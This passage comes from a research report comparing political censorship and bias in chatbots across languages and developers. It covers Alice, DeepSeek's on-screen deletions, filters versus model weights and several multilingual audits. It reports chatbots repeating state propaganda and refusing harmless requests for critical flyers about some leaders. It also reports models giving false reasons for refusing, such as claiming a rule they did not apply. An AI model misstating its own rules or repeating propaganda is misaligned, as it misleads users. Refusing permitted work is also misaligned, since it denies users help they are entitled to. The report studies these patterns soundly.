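| Alice | Russian | Refused | 0 of 7 |
| Alice | Russian | Endorsed Kremlin claims | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| DeepSeek | Russian | Endorsed Kremlin claims | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | All three | Accurate | 86% to 95% |

Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that Alice mostly either refused or repeated Kremlin claims when asked in Ukrainian. The Western chatbots never endorsed those claims outright, but in 5% to 19% of replies they presented established facts as matters of perspective.

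Seven questions are too few to estimate a refusal rate precisely. If Alice refused six of them, its true refusal rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. Each chatbot also answered each question only once per language, and *Stochastic lies*, an earlier audit of chatbots on the same subject, found that their answers vary between runs. Even so, the difference between Alice's English and Russian refusals is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 on a sign test). DeepSeek gave two pro-Kremlin replies in Russian and none in English, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5), although Chupilkin's study of 112 languages gives reason to expect a shift in that direction.

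Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice's screen while it answered, in English, a question about whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice first wrote that there was no evidence that Ukraine had organised the killings and that investigations pointed to the Russian military. Seconds later, according to Respublica's *Censored AI*, a stock phrase replaced that text, saying that Alice might be mistaken on some topics and ending, "It's better to stay silent."

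In the newspaper article *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi concludes that Alice "knows the truth" and that Yandex programmed Alice to hide it. The recording shows that a factual answer existed and that something in the service removed it, but it does not establish the intention behind the removal. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, the project's own method page, states that the audit does not aim to prove intent or infer causes.

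The results could also arise without different rules for English and Russian. Suppose Yandex's filter blocks any reply that blames the Russian army, whatever the language. If the model blames the army in six of seven English drafts and none of its Russian drafts, the filter will block six replies in English and none in Russian. The model's training would then have caused the difference between the drafts, and the filter would have turned it into a difference in refusals. Samokhodskyi's audit can't distinguish this from a special rule for English, because users see only the drafts that pass the filter and the few that appear briefly before it removes them.

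A later test in English supports the idea that the rule is narrow. Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) put nine questions to Alice on 21 July 2026. Alice declined to answer who started the war, who was responsible for starting it and who was responsible for its continuation. It answered the other six questions, and in one answer it called the conflict a war and mentioned that international legal analysis treats it as aggression.

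When asked in English who started the war, Alice gave the stock phrase in Russian. A fixed message inserted by the service would explain the switch better than a refusal the model composed for this user. When the writers added "In English", Alice replied "Russia." The model could therefore produce the answer, and the filter did not catch it the second time.

These results also differ from those of Noels and colleagues, who found that Russian models refused most in Russian. Yandex may have changed its rules since those 2024 models, or questions about political figures may trigger different rules from questions about the war.

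### Answers that disappear from the screen

DeepSeek's app has removed answers in several languages. For *The answers that disappear* (2026), AIthropology Lab put six questions about feminism in China to nine models in Spanish and Chinese on 17 November 2026. One question, asked in Spanish, was whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts.

DeepSeek's app shows the model's reasoning and web searches while it works. It found 29 results, opened five pages and began to summarise reports of closed accounts. It also correctly identified "extreme feminism" as a target of the Chinese internet regulator's clean-up campaigns. The app then replaced all of this with one line saying that the question was beyond its current scope and suggesting another subject.

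A language model produces text piece by piece, and the app displays each piece as it arrives. The model can add a correction, but it cannot delete what is already on the screen. Another part of the service has to do that:

1. The model writes part of an answer, and the app displays it.
2. A separate check reads the question, the answer so far, or both.
3. If the check finds something forbidden, the app deletes the text and shows a stock message.

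The timing of a deletion can suggest what triggered the check. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole list vanished when the app began to print "Liu", the family name of the dissident Liu Xiaobo. The question was harmless, so the check must have been applied to the answer.

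A list of forbidden names could produce that result, but other cases suggest a more flexible check. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes hundreds of questions about labour rights, asked in Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek began to answer some of them before the text disappeared. Gazzetta concludes that DeepSeek blocks certain meanings, whatever words express them. A classifier could do this, much as Frank's probes detected political prompts on subjects absent from their training data.

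The stable wording of the stock message is further evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 DeepSeek's app deleted its answers about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs and replaced them with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The message was almost identical in November 2026. Newly trained models would probably word their own refusals differently over nearly two years, while a message stored in the app can stay the same.

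DeepSeek's filter evidently applies to languages other than Chinese, since it removed an answer in Spanish, but it may be stricter in Chinese. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested the app for the German broadcaster DW with four political questions about Taiwan. In Chinese, DeepSeek ignored three and answered the fourth with official slogans. In English, it gave long answers to all four, but DW reports that one disappeared within two seconds. Only the English deletion is clear evidence of a filter, because the model itself may have produced the slogans.

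Counting the answers that disappear from the screen gives only a minimum for how many a filter blocks, because a company can also check the question before the model starts, or hold back the reply until it passes the check. If the filter blocks either one, the user sees what looks like an ordinary refusal. A company that wants to avoid embarrassing recordings of answers disappearing has a good reason to choose this design.

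### Comparing the weights with the app

The best way to separate the filter from the model is to put the same questions to the downloadable weights and to the live app. Let W be the refusal rate of the weights alone and A the refusal rate of the app. The filter and the rest of the service then add F = A − W. The difference between two languages in the app is

A(Russian) − A(English) = [W(Russian) − W(English)] + [F(Russian) − F(English)]

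In an invented example, the app refuses 60% of questions in Russian and 20% in English, while the model's weights alone refuse 15% and 10%. The model accounts for 5 points of the 40-point gap, and the service adds the other 35. Comparing how the app treats Russian and English answers with the same content can show whether the service has different rules for the two languages. If it blocks only the Russian answer, the rule depends on the language. If it blocks both, the rule is probably the same.

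Comparing an app with the model's downloadable weights can show where the restrictions come from only if both use the same version of the model. The tester also has to turn off web search and give the weights any hidden instructions that the app adds to each question. Early comparisons of DeepSeek did not meet these conditions. Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in versions that run on a user's own computer, but those were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the full one. Sherwood News ran a downloadable version on a laptop and got refusals similar to those in the app. DeepSeek probably restricts answers both in the weights and in the app, but these tests can't show how much each contributes.

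GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, would be a good candidate for comparing a model with its live service, because anyone can download the weights of GigaChat 3. In one informal test of the downloaded model on 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, it refused two questions in English and three in Russian. It also gave three answers with a pro-Russian slant, all in Russian. GPT-4o also gave three slanted answers in Russian. The test did not include the live GigaChat service, but if the service refused most of the same questions, a filter would be the likely reason. The test only illustrates the method, because it used so few questions and an automated judge.

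Google does not release Gemini's weights, so outsiders cannot run the model themselves. They can instead compare Gemini's programming interface, where developers can turn off most of the safety filters, with the app, where users cannot. Noels and colleagues used both, but with a different version of Gemini in each, so any difference could come from the model as well as the filters.

### Why a company would treat languages differently

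Companies may adopt such rules to avoid bad publicity as well as for political censorship. VentureBeat reported that in 2023 Bard would not answer a question in English about the current situation in Israel and Palestine, though it answered the matching question about Russia and Ukraine. Quartz reports that Gizmodo later gave 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots, and Gemini refused half of them. Google evidently restricts sensitive subjects well beyond Russian politics. This caution explains why Gemini refuses political questions in every language, but not why Bard refused questions in Russian about Putin so much more often than those about Biden.

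Weak moderation tools could lead a cautious company to block more in some languages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* notes that published filters are mainly for English, and that people may try to evade a Russian filter by writing Russian words in Latin letters or typing on the wrong keyboard layout. A company whose filter can't reliably tell harmful Russian questions from harmless ones may decide to block the whole subject. That could explain why Bard often refused Russian questions about Biden and Zelensky as well as Putin, but it explains the extra refusals about Putin only if Google considered mistakes about him more serious. Weak tools can also block less than they should.

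For Yandex, the law is the more obvious reason. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alice would not say whom Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding an answer was "the best thing we can do" because a bad one would probably have led to a ban, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) reports that he also said the company could face criminal prosecution on some subjects.

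In an account reposted by Information World Watch's *The head of the Human Rights Council criticized “Alice” and “Marusya”* (2024), Kraynov denied that the refusals were ideological and said that Yandex did not edit Alice's replies. His statement is hard to reconcile with the answer about Bucha that disappeared in the later audit, unless Yandex changed its practice after 2024.

The same account describes a clearer example of a rule outside the model. Sberbank's head, German Gref, said prosecutors had summoned Sberbank and Yandex after a complaint that Sberbank's image generator did not draw the Russian flag properly. The generator then stopped creating state symbols and showed a ready-made picture instead.

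Refusing to answer also carried risks for Yandex. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that Alice's refusals gave grounds to treat the company's managers as "foreign agents", a label that brings legal restrictions in Russia. In one of his examples, reported in The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, Alice gave the distance from Kyiv to the Russian city of Belgorod as 429 km, then refused when he asked again, although it gave other distances.

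If both factual answers and refusals are risky in Russian, repeating the official account is the safest choice. Alice avoided the question about Bucha in 2024, but in the 2026 audit it said in Russian that the massacre was staged. Pressure to repeat the official account would produce this change, but nobody has shown that Yandex made it for that reason, and new training text or a new model could also have caused it. Alice mostly refused in English, where Russian officials had less reason to demand the official account, but a factual answer could still have caused Yandex legal trouble at home.

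## Language and developer compared on the same questions

Explanations differ on whether the language of a question or the developer of the model matters more. A fair way to compare the two is to ask American and Chinese models the same questions in both English and Chinese.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) makes the fullest comparison of this kind. Lim and Röttger collected 13,374 news articles, about half from American outlets about China and the rest from Chinese outlets about the United States, and chose 30 political issues from each set. The China-related issues include Tibet, Covid-19 and TikTok's Chinese ownership, and the US-related ones include gun violence, Taiwan policy and the plan to annex Greenland.

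The study put each of 60 issues into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", in three framings and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as a refusal or as one of five positions from wholly favourable to wholly critical. Judging by the published counts, the main results use 12,000 replies per model, probably from one of the three framings.

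### The interaction on issues about China

On the 30 China-related issues, the four models refused and praised at these rates:

| Model | Refusals, English | Refusals, Chinese | Wholly favourable, English | Wholly favourable, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 0.9% | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| American average | 1.45% | 1.25% | 6.5% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
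| Qwen-3 | 1.7% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 29.5% |
| Chinese-made average | 1.1% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 29.85% |

In English, the two groups refused about equally often. When the language changed to Chinese, the American average fell by 0.2 points and the Chinese-made average rose by 3.4. The interaction is the difference between these changes:

(4.5 − 1.1) − (1.25 − 1.45) = 3.6 points

The extra refusals therefore appeared only when a Chinese-made model received a request in Chinese. Testing only in English would have shown no difference in refusals between developers, and testing only American models would have shown no difference between languages.

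Opinions followed a different pattern, changing with language in both groups. Wholly favourable replies were much more common in Chinese for all four models, rising by 12.9 points for the American pair and 21.25 points for the Chinese-made pair.

The American and Chinese-made models both gave more favourable replies in Chinese than in English, and their increases look more alike when measured in odds than in percentage points. The odds of a favourable reply are the number of favourable replies divided by the number of other replies. In Chinese, these odds were about 3.5 times as high as in English for the American models and 4.5 times as high for the Chinese-made ones. For refusals, the two groups differ clearly on both scales. The odds of a refusal were slightly lower in Chinese than in English for the American models and about four times as high for the Chinese-made ones.

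All these refusal rates are small. Even when they wrote in Chinese about China, the Chinese-made models refused only 270 of 6,000 requests. The rise in favourable replies was about six times as large as the rise in refusals. Lim and Röttger also had few refusals on which to check the judge. Its overall accuracy was similar in both languages, but they tested it on a random sample of 500 replies, which at these rates would contain only seven or eight refusals.

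### Three issues with most of the extra refusals

The 4.5% average conceals large differences between issues. The rates below combine all four models in the columns for language, and both languages in the columns for developer:

| Issue | English | Chinese | American models | Chinese-made models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign surveillance | 3.0% | 19.25% | 1.5% | 20.75% |
| The NBA and pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong | 1.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
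| Chinese cyber-espionage | 2.25% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 14.25% |
| The treatment of Uyghurs | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Trump's outreach to China before his second term | 12.75% | 12.5% | 15.25% | 10.0% |

Across the 30 issues, the models refused 152 requests in English and 345 in Chinese. The first three issues in the table account for 164 of the 193 extra refusals in Chinese. The published rates are not broken down by both language and developer for each issue, but they limit what the combined rates could be. On the first three issues, the Chinese-made models must have refused between 24% and 39% of requests in Chinese. On the other 27, they refused less than 2%.

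So in Chinese, these models often refused questions on a few subjects, rather than occasionally refusing questions on every subject. They may have learned to refuse those subjects, but a filter in the service that blocks a short list of topics could produce the same result.

Surprisingly, the list does not include Tibet or the Uyghurs, which are at least as sensitive. This is possibly because the Chinese government has a favourable account of its rule in Tibet and Xinjiang, which a model can repeat. The government denies that it carries out cyber-espionage, so it has no favourable account of it, and a model trained to avoid criticism may have little choice but to refuse. This explanation fits the NBA issue less well.

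All the models refused fairly often, in both languages, when asked about Trump's outreach to China, and this topic accounts for 61 of the American models' 162 refusals. The events took place in late 2024, probably after the training data of at least some of the models ended, so many of these refusals may have been responses saying that the model had no information. If so, the total overstates the American models' reluctance to discuss China.

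Yang and colleagues' photograph study provides a second set of results with all four combinations. Every model received the same number of prompts, so one can work out the rates for the seven Chinese-made models from the published averages:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, seven Chinese-made models | about 5.3% | about 4.1% |
| Refusals, two other models | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Steering, seven Chinese-made models | about 7.1% | about 18.7% |
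| Steering, two other models | 1.6% | 6.4% |

Yang and colleagues also found that Chinese prompts increased steering in both groups, roughly tripling its odds in every model. They describe this as a nearly constant shift that does not depend on the developer. Chinese-made models steered 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as the others, depending on the judge. Lim and Röttger found extra refusals, but in Yang and colleagues' study refusals fell in both groups, perhaps because models seldom refuse to describe a picture.

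### How far language and developer change opinions

To compare the two factors across all 60 issues, Lim and Röttger used a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It shows how different two sets of proportions are. Suppose P lists the share of replies with each of the six labels in English, and Q lists the shares in Chinese. The midpoint M is the average of the two lists, and the divergence is the average distance of P and Q from it:

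JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the proportions are identical. If the two lists have no label in common, it is 1 with logarithms to base 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose 20% of replies are favourable in English and 50% in Chinese, and the rest are neutral. The midpoint is 35% favourable, and the divergence is about 0.07 in base 2 or 0.05 in natural logarithms.

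Lim and Röttger measured the effect of language by comparing English and Chinese replies from models made in the same country. They measured the effect of developer origin by comparing replies from American and Chinese-made models in the same language. The average divergence was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for developer origin.

Language thus had a slightly larger average effect than the developer. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation (p = 0.04), and the scores vary far more between issues than between the two factors. The measure also ignores direction, so a move towards praise counts the same as an equally large move towards criticism. Because so few of the replies were refusals, the result is almost entirely about opinions and does not show that language affects refusals more than the developer does.

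The balance differs between the two sets of issues. Language had the larger effect on 19 of the 30 China-related issues, and developer origin on 20 of the 30 US-related ones. Averages of the scores for individual issues, which are a little higher than the overall figures, show the same split:

| Issues | Effect of language | Effect of developer origin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 about China | 0.109 | 0.083 |
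| 30 about the United States | 0.044 | 0.058 |

Only 19 of the 60 issues showed a statistically significant difference between the two effects, so many of the individual comparisons could have gone either way. These are some of the clearest cases:

| Issue | Effect of language | Effect of developer origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.348 | 0.104 |
| China's response to Covid-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
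| China's push for technological self-reliance | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| The treatment of Uyghurs | 0.172 | 0.467 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.021 | 0.096 |

On Tibet and the Uyghurs, the developer mattered more than twice as much as the language in Lim and Röttger's scores, although they write that language effects are strongest on China-related issues of sovereignty and human rights. Without those two issues, the developer's average effect on China-related issues falls from 0.083 to 0.057, while the effect of language stays above 0.10. The developer apparently matters most on the few subjects where the Chinese government tolerates the least dissent, as the legal explanation predicts, and language matters more than the developer on the rest.

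Even on those few subjects, developers differed more when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English. Lim and Röttger measured how strongly the developer's country was associated with the label of a reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions about the Uyghurs, the association was 0.60 in English and 0.94 in Chinese. Across all the China-related issues, it was 0.11 in English and 0.22 in Chinese.

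Translation may account for some of the language effect. In English, "foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation, but the Chinese version is closer to a neutral phrase about influence abroad. The Chinese wording for "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" is a respectful phrase that might appear in a book title. Lim and Röttger checked their translations for equivalent meaning, but phrases with the same meaning can still differ in tone.

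The replies on US-related issues are harder to explain by training text. If models absorb the views in Chinese text, all of them should criticise the United States more in Chinese. The Chinese-made models did, with the share of mostly or wholly critical replies rising from 19.1% to 30.3%. For the American models, the share fell slightly, from 14.2% to 12.2%. Some of these issues, such as panda diplomacy and youth exchanges, hardly concern American conduct, and each group has only two models. Still, text shared by both groups cannot explain why the change of language affected them in opposite directions. The developers may have trained their models on different Chinese text, or taught them different responses afterwards.

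Lim and Röttger treat the results on developer origin as descriptive because the companies also differ in their training data and post-training. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Fourteen models in six languages

Researchers need to test languages besides English and Chinese to tell whether models refuse more in their developer's own language or simply in Chinese. Noels and colleagues at Ghent University asked models about political figures in all six official UN languages. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals. The researchers excluded another 8.8% from further analysis because they described the wrong person or were otherwise unreliable.

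| Models | Language with the most refusals | People they refused most often |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat, YandexGPT (Russia) | Russian, and also Spanish for YandexGPT | Born in Russia |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (China) | Arabic | Born in China |
| Claude, GPT-4o (United States) | Chinese | No clear pattern |
| Mistral (France) | Arabic | No clear pattern |
| Gemini with its default filters (United States) | Little difference, high in all | Born in the United States and other developed countries |

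Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to a provider's domestic audience. Both columns support this for the Russian models. Only the second column supports it for the Chinese-made models, which refused more often about Chinese people but not more often in Chinese. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was an exception, as it did not clearly refuse more often about Chinese people.

No single effect of language fits all the models. Claude and GPT-4o did not refuse most in English, so models do not generally refuse most in their developer's home language. Chinese training text does not cause refusals in every model either, since DeepSeek and Qwen did not refuse most in Chinese.

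Some of the refusals may be harmless, because Noels and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the model said it did not know the person. A model that recognises a minor politician's name in English may not recognise it in Chinese or Arabic script, where foreign names look quite different. That could explain part of the rise in refusals for Claude and GPT-4o in Chinese, and for Mistral in Arabic. It is a much less likely explanation for Russian models that refused in Russian to describe people born in Russia.

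Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, which they defined as failing to mention praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese people, but it left out a lot about them. The test is less fair to non-Western models, because most of the models that set the standard are Western. It also rests on few cases, since the models reached the 80% threshold on accusations of crimes for only 9 of the 57 people born in China.

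### The country a request is about

Noels and colleagues' results also depend on a third factor, the subject country, whose effect is easy to mistake for an effect of language.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models using only English requests, so the language of the question did not vary. It sent the requests from an address in Australia, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with the extra safety filters turned off. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities and five that don't. The Board counted a request as refused if the model declined, or if it wrote a flyer or poem without any criticism.

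The language models refused to write a critical flyer or poem 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% of the time for the others. In a statistical model that allows for differences between language models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. With only ten places, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 27.

The Board also reports how often three American models refused to write a protest flyer about a named leader, out of five attempts each:

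| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
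| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | not reported | 5 | 5 |

The query language and the law where the developer is based cannot explain these differences, because both stayed the same from row to row. The subject country's law might explain them, if the models had learned about it from their training text. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy when it declined to criticise the king. But all three models treated Erdoğan differently from at least one other leader of a restrictive country, or treated him like a democratic leader, so the law is at best part of the explanation.

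The stated reasons were often false. Claude declined to make a flyer about Erdoğan, saying its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", yet it made all five flyers about Trump. Gemini told users that it does not criticise world leaders, but it criticised several. The Board found these contradictions by making matched requests about different leaders. A user who asked about only one leader would not have noticed them.

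Taiwan is another exception to the legal pattern. It strongly protects free speech, but Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47.5% and 7.5%. The models may have reacted to the dispute over Taiwan's status rather than to any law.

The same table gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate on Taiwan, but the Board writes that this model refused none of the requests. Swapping the table's labels for the Google and DeepSeek models would make the figures match the text, and the 25% would then belong to DeepSeek-V3.

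A Chinese developer made little difference to refusals in this test:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The refusal rates of DeepSeek's models fell within the range of the American ones, but DeepSeek's models stood out when the Board asked for opinions. On whether Chinese leaders and institutions were doing well, deserved support or should be protested against, DeepSeek-V3 gave the favourable answer all 60 times, while Grok 4 Fast did so once in 60. So even in English, the developer affected opinions about China much more than it affected refusals.

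Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that naming China raised refusals of English requests much more in Chinese-made models than in American ones. They asked for help with political action in China alone, whereas the Board's refusal rates for each model combine China with four other restrictive countries. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* also found the most refusals on Chinese and Russian material and the fewest on American and French. But models that refused often for one country generally also refused often for the others, which suggests that each model's overall tendency to refuse matters as well as the country.

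### Why studies disagree about the size of the language effect

Some studies find that changing the language of a question reverses a model's position, while others find that it hardly matters. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked models which side was right in disputes between countries with different languages, using the languages of both sides. In 36.7% of cases, which matches 18 of 49 combinations of seven models and seven disputes, the model took opposite positions in the two languages. For instance, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

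Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found only "marginal differences" between English, Chinese, Russian and French. They described 109 historical events, such as the Korean War, and gave each model two national views of the event. The model could choose either view, call both correct or call both misleading. Their percentages for the 14 events that involved the United States and China convert to these counts:

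| Model | American view, English | American view, Chinese | Chinese view, English | Chinese view, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| GigaChat-Max | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Total, out of 56 | 29 | 28 | 11 | 16 |

Total support for the American view hardly changed because two models moved towards it when asked in Chinese and two moved away. Support for the Chinese view rose by five choices out of 56, as other studies would predict, but the rise could easily be chance. "Marginal" describes the average change better than the changes in individual models, and 14 events are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

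The studies probably disagree mainly because they differ in how much the models had to supply themselves. Alali and colleagues asked direct questions without giving any arguments, so each model had to draw on what it had learned, and the language of the question could influence what it drew on. Salnikov and colleagues put both arguments in the prompt, so the models had less need to draw on their training text. Lim and Röttger asked for letters, reports and novels, which left the models even more freedom than direct questions did, and found a clear language effect.

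In Salnikov and colleagues' study, the wording of the prompt mattered far more than its language. When they told the models in English to answer as a Chinese patriot, every model chose the Chinese view for at least 13 of the 14 events. Just naming the country behind each view reduced GigaChat-Max's choices of the American view from ten to two. The developer's country also had little visible effect. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, preferred the American view to the Soviet one by 64% to 28%.

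The 36.7% also depends on how replies were counted. Alali and colleagues assigned each reply to one side or the other, so a model close to the middle could reverse its position after a small change. Even in English, rewording the question about the Kashmir dispute changed at least one of three answers in eight of the nine models. The 36.7% therefore includes some reversals that a second set of English questions might also have produced.

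The choice of topic can affect whether language or developer appears to matter more. In Alali and colleagues' test, changing the language altered DeepSeek's position on seven issues, the most of any model. On four of the five questions about China's own policies, DeepSeek supported the government under every method tested, including questions in Chinese. On the fifth, about Xinjiang, its position changed under two of the methods. Researchers who studied only territorial disputes would therefore conclude that DeepSeek is very sensitive to language, while those who studied only Chinese policy would conclude that its developer fixed its positions.

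Pan and Xu counted refusals to questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and found that the developer mattered more than the language. Waight and colleagues compared the favourability of answers, and found that language had a large effect. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) quotes an example from their work. Asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied in English that it is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. A count of refusals would miss this difference, because ChatGPT answered in both languages.

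The results also depend on which models and languages are compared. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, using 1,118 sensitive prompts in 13 languages. Evasive or partial replies made up 14.3% of the total in German and 24.9% in Zulu. On the Chinese set of prompts about religion, DeepSeek's online service restricted its replies almost twenty times as often as GPT-4o-mini did.

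Those two results are not comparable, although they make the developer look far more important than the language. The first averages over many models and subjects, while the second compares two very different models on one subject. The gap between German and Zulu may also come from weak coverage of Zulu, which is unrelated to the politics of either language. Lipphardt and colleagues found that the user's location mattered as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted German political prompts about 74% more often, in relative terms, for requests from India than for requests from Brazil. Studies that send every prompt from one place avoid this problem.
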